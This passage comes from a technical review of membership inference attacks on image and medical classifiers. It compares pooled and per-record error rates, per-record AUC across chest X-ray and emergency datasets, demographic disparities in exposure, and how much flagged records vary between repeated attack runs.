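With a single threshold for all records, all the false positives fall on odd photographs, because no plausible output could give a typical one a high LiRA score. The pooled TPR is also higher than the average TPR would be if each record's FPR were 0.1%. Pooled and per-record rates can differ by much more than in this example. If 1% of the records account for all the false positives, a pooled FPR of 0.1% means an average FPR of 10% for those records. The people an attacker is most likely to accuse wrongly therefore face a much higher error rate than the published one.

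Jälkö and colleagues correct this by normalizing each record's outputs before pooling them. The evaluator subtracts the mean of the OUT models, divides by their standard deviation, and reverses the sign if the record's IN mean is below its OUT mean. If the outputs are Gaussian, every record's non-member scores then follow the same distribution, so any threshold gives every record the same FPR. Offline LiRA normalizes scores in nearly the same way, so it doesn't have this problem. When the IN and OUT standard deviations differ, the normalized score is no longer the strongest possible test, but its FPR is still correct.

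They tested the correction on census records and on CIFAR-10, using pre-trained models adapted to small training sets. As a reference, they trained 4,096 models and averaged the true per-record TPRs at an FPR of 1%. Ordinary pooling gave a TPR above the reference in every setting. Normalizing the scores gave a TPR close to the reference, even with 64 models. Also correcting for finite-population bias lowered all the estimates but didn't change this pattern.

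Ordinary pooling is useful when an attacker tests thousands of people and wants as many correct accusations as possible for a fixed total of wrong ones. Such an attacker should concentrate on the unusual records, and the pooled TPR measures how well that works. The normalized figure is a better measure of the average person's risk. Jälkö and colleagues warn that neither figure shows the risk to the most exposed person.

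### An AUC for each record

Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, propose a per-record measure that needs only 200 models. They train each model on a random half of the patients, so roughly 100 models are trained on any given record and 100 are not. For each group, they take the mean and standard deviation of the models' outputs for that record. If both sets of outputs are Gaussian, the AUC formula from the section on data splits gives the record's AUC, which is the probability that a model trained on the record gives a higher output for it than a model that wasn't. The AUC is 99.6% for the odd photograph and 56% for the typical one. Every model contributes to the estimate for every record, so the method needs only about as many models as an ordinary LiRA evaluation.

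Knolle and colleagues applied this to seven medical datasets, including X-rays, mammograms, heart recordings and emergency department records. They gave each patient the highest AUC among that patient's records, because recognizing one record is enough to reveal the patient. In every dataset a small group of patients was highly exposed, even though the ROC curves over all records were close to random guessing. Some emergency patients still had high AUCs when the attacker knew only basic details such as age, sex, main complaints and vital signs.

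Larger models exposed more people. In a collection of skin images, no image had an attack AUC of 0.95 or more with the smallest model. The share of such images rose to one in 10,000 with a larger network of the same type, and to one in ten with a large pre-trained network, which was also much better at diagnosis.

In the emergency data, records of patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, were 126% more common among the 1% most exposed records than in the whole dataset. Records of Black patients were 31% more common. Small groups were generally over-represented, which agrees with Aerni and colleagues' finding that unusual records are the most exposed.

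Knolle and colleagues also found that all of a patient's records have to be on the same side of the split. When they split by record instead, the attack looked weaker for patients with several similar records. Many models that counted as not trained on one X-ray had probably trained on another X-ray of the same person.

Taking a patient's highest AUC can overstate the risk for patients with more images, who have more chances of a high value by luck. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) checked this by assigning membership at random, so that no patient could really be exposed. The top 1% of patients still had AUCs of about 0.61 or more. That is about what chance should produce, since the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.04 for an AUC near 0.5 with 100 models on each side. Askari and Golnari found that an apparent link between a patient's number of images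 and exposure came largely from taking the maximum. They also report the average over a patient's records and the AUC of one random record.

The main results show how the measures compare on the same models, which are small classifiers trained on the outputs of two pre-trained image networks, BiomedCLIP and RAD-DINO. The data are chest X-rays from 10,500 patients. RAD-DINO's developers had already used these X-rays in pre-training, so the RAD-DINO figures aren't a clean test.

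| Network and classifier | AUC, all records | TPR at 0.1% FPR, all records | AUC at the 99th percentile of patients | Patients with an AUC of 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP, linear | 0.568 | 0.5% | 0.725 | 0.0% |
| RAD-DINO, linear | 0.694 | 2.9% | 0.918 | 1.4% |
| BiomedCLIP, one hidden layer | 0.698 | 1.6% | 0.939 | 2.9% |
| RAD-DINO, one hidden layer | 0.907 | 12.4% | 1.000 | 59.6% |

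The two middle rows have almost the same overall AUC. The linear RAD-DINO classifier looks riskier by TPR at a low FPR, but the BiomedCLIP classifier has twice as many patients with an AUC of 0.9 or more. The models in the other two rows leak the most and the least by every measure.

### Whether the objections to AUC still apply

The main objection to AUC was that it averages a few exposed people with many safe ones. That objection doesn't apply to a per-record AUC, which describes one record only. The other objection, that most of the AUC comes from FPRs no attacker would accept, still stands. If a record's IN and OUT outputs are Gaussian with equal standard deviations, its TPR at a given FPR follows from its AUC:

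TPR = Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC)).

| Per-record AUC | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3% |
| 0.7 | 0.9% |
| 0.9 | 10% |
| 0.95 | 22% |
| 0.99 | 58% |
| 0.999 | 90% |

Knolle and colleagues describe an AUC of 0.95 or more as near-perfect attack success. But at an AUC of 0.95, an attacker who accepts an FPR of 0.1% would miss the patient in almost four out of five models. With 200 models, the standard error at that AUC is about 0.016, so the true AUC could easily be anywhere from 0.92 to 0.98, and the TPR at 0.1% FPR anywhere from 13% to 45%.

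The conversion can also be far off when the standard deviations differ. For the odd photograph, it gives a TPR of 76%, but the offline attack's actual TPR is 43%, because outputs vary more among models not trained on the photograph than among models trained on it.

Some leaks barely show up in the AUC. SELENA's canaries were exposed only when their duplicate was also in the training set. If membership makes no difference the rest of the time, such a record has an AUC of about 0.75, which corresponds to a TPR below 2% in the table, yet the attack found more than half of the canaries. The same problem arose with Attack A, except that here the attacker is certain in some training runs and guesses in others. Jälkö and colleagues make a similar point, though they consider per-record AUC a good measure of the overall risk to the worst-off individuals.

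Per-record AUC therefore seems well suited to finding out who is exposed and whether one model exposes more people than another, but less suited to showing how confidently an attacker could identify someone as a member. Jälkö and colleagues give formulas for calculating a per-record TPR at a low FPR from the four means and standard deviations, without training more models. The result depends on the Gaussian curve being accurate far into its tail, which 100 models can't confirm. Askari and Golnari found that the formula's AUCs agreed with AUCs calculated directly from the outputs, but that supports the Gaussian assumption only for the AUC. Both medical studies also drew their training sets from a fixed pool, so finite-population bias has probably raised their AUCs somewhat.

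### Flagged records change from run to run

Many people use these attacks to decide which records need protection, or to check whether a developer has removed a record from a model. Both uses work only if repeating the attack flags mostly the same records.

In *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated seven attacks on the same target model with the same auxiliary data, changing only the random seed. They compared the lists of correctly flagged members using the Jaccard index, which is the number of records on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of equal length that share two thirds of their records have an index of 0.5. The average index was below 0.4 for every attack except the loss attack, which has no random element. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues cite this result for an FPR of 0.1%, but Wang and colleagues measured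 it at an FPR of 0.1, which is 10%.

Most of the variation came from how the attacker shuffled and divided the auxiliary data. Changing the shadow models' starting weights made little difference, and training more shadow models helped only slightly. The lists overlapped very little at stricter thresholds. At an FPR of 0.1%, most of the attacks found fewer than ten of about 15,000 members consistently across repeated runs.

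Different attacks also found different people. At an FPR of 10%, the sets of members that two attacks each found in every run typically had a Jaccard index below 0.1. An auditor who runs only the attack with the best published TPR can therefore miss people whom a weaker attack would expose. Combining the lists finds many more members but also adds false positives, so the combined attack has a higher FPR than any single run.

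Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues retrained all the models, including the targets. They ran online LiRA on CIFAR-10 12 times with the same settings but different seeds, training 256 models each time. Each run produced a list of the records that the attack identified as members for at least one of the 128 models trained on them.

| How the list is made | Shared by two runs (average) | Jaccard, two runs | Shared by all 12 runs | On at least one of the 12 lists | Jaccard, 12 runs |
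|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR of 0.001% | 954 | 49.8% | 367 | 4,833 | 7.6% |
| FPR of 0.1% | 4,239 | 52.1% | 2,748 | 18,132 | 15.2% |
| Top 1% by exposure (500 records) | 330 | 50.2% | 134 | 1,153 | 11.6% |
| Top 10% by exposure (5,000 records) | 4,157 | 71.6% | 2,633 | 7,851 | 33.5% |

The 12-run figures overstate the instability. A record that the attack finds in only 0.5% of models has a 47% chance of being found in at least one of 128, so weakly exposed records appear in some runs and not others by chance, and the combined list grows as runs are added. But the results were still unstable when Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues counted only records that the attack found in at least 64 of the 128 models trained on them and never wrongly flagged in the others. No record met this standard in all 12 runs, although 401 met it in at least one.

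They conclude that a record's vulnerability depends on the model and on chance events in training, as well as on the record itself. This is consistent with the 99.9% reported by Aerni and colleagues, who averaged over thousands of training runs and used undefended models. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues appear to have used their regularized models, in which few records stand out strongly.

Ranking the records by exposure, as in the last two rows, gives more consistent results across runs than listing those above a strict threshold. The ranking uses the gap between a record's typical LiRA scores in the IN and OUT models. Across all records, its rank correlation between runs was about 0.83. Lists of the top 2.24% had about as many records common to all 12 runs as lists made at an FPR of 0.001%, but only 2,280 records appeared on at least one of the top-2.24% lists, compared with 4,833 for the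 threshold lists.

If a hospital runs one such audit and gives extra protection to the 1% of patients who look most exposed, a second audit would replace about a third of them. Most of the patients it added would have ranked close to the cutoff in the first audit. In the CIFAR-10 runs, about 90% of the records that reached the top 1% in some other run were in the top 6% of any given run. The hospital would do better to protect a much longer list or to average the rankings over several runs, and it shouldn't tell a patient who isn't on the list that their record is safe.
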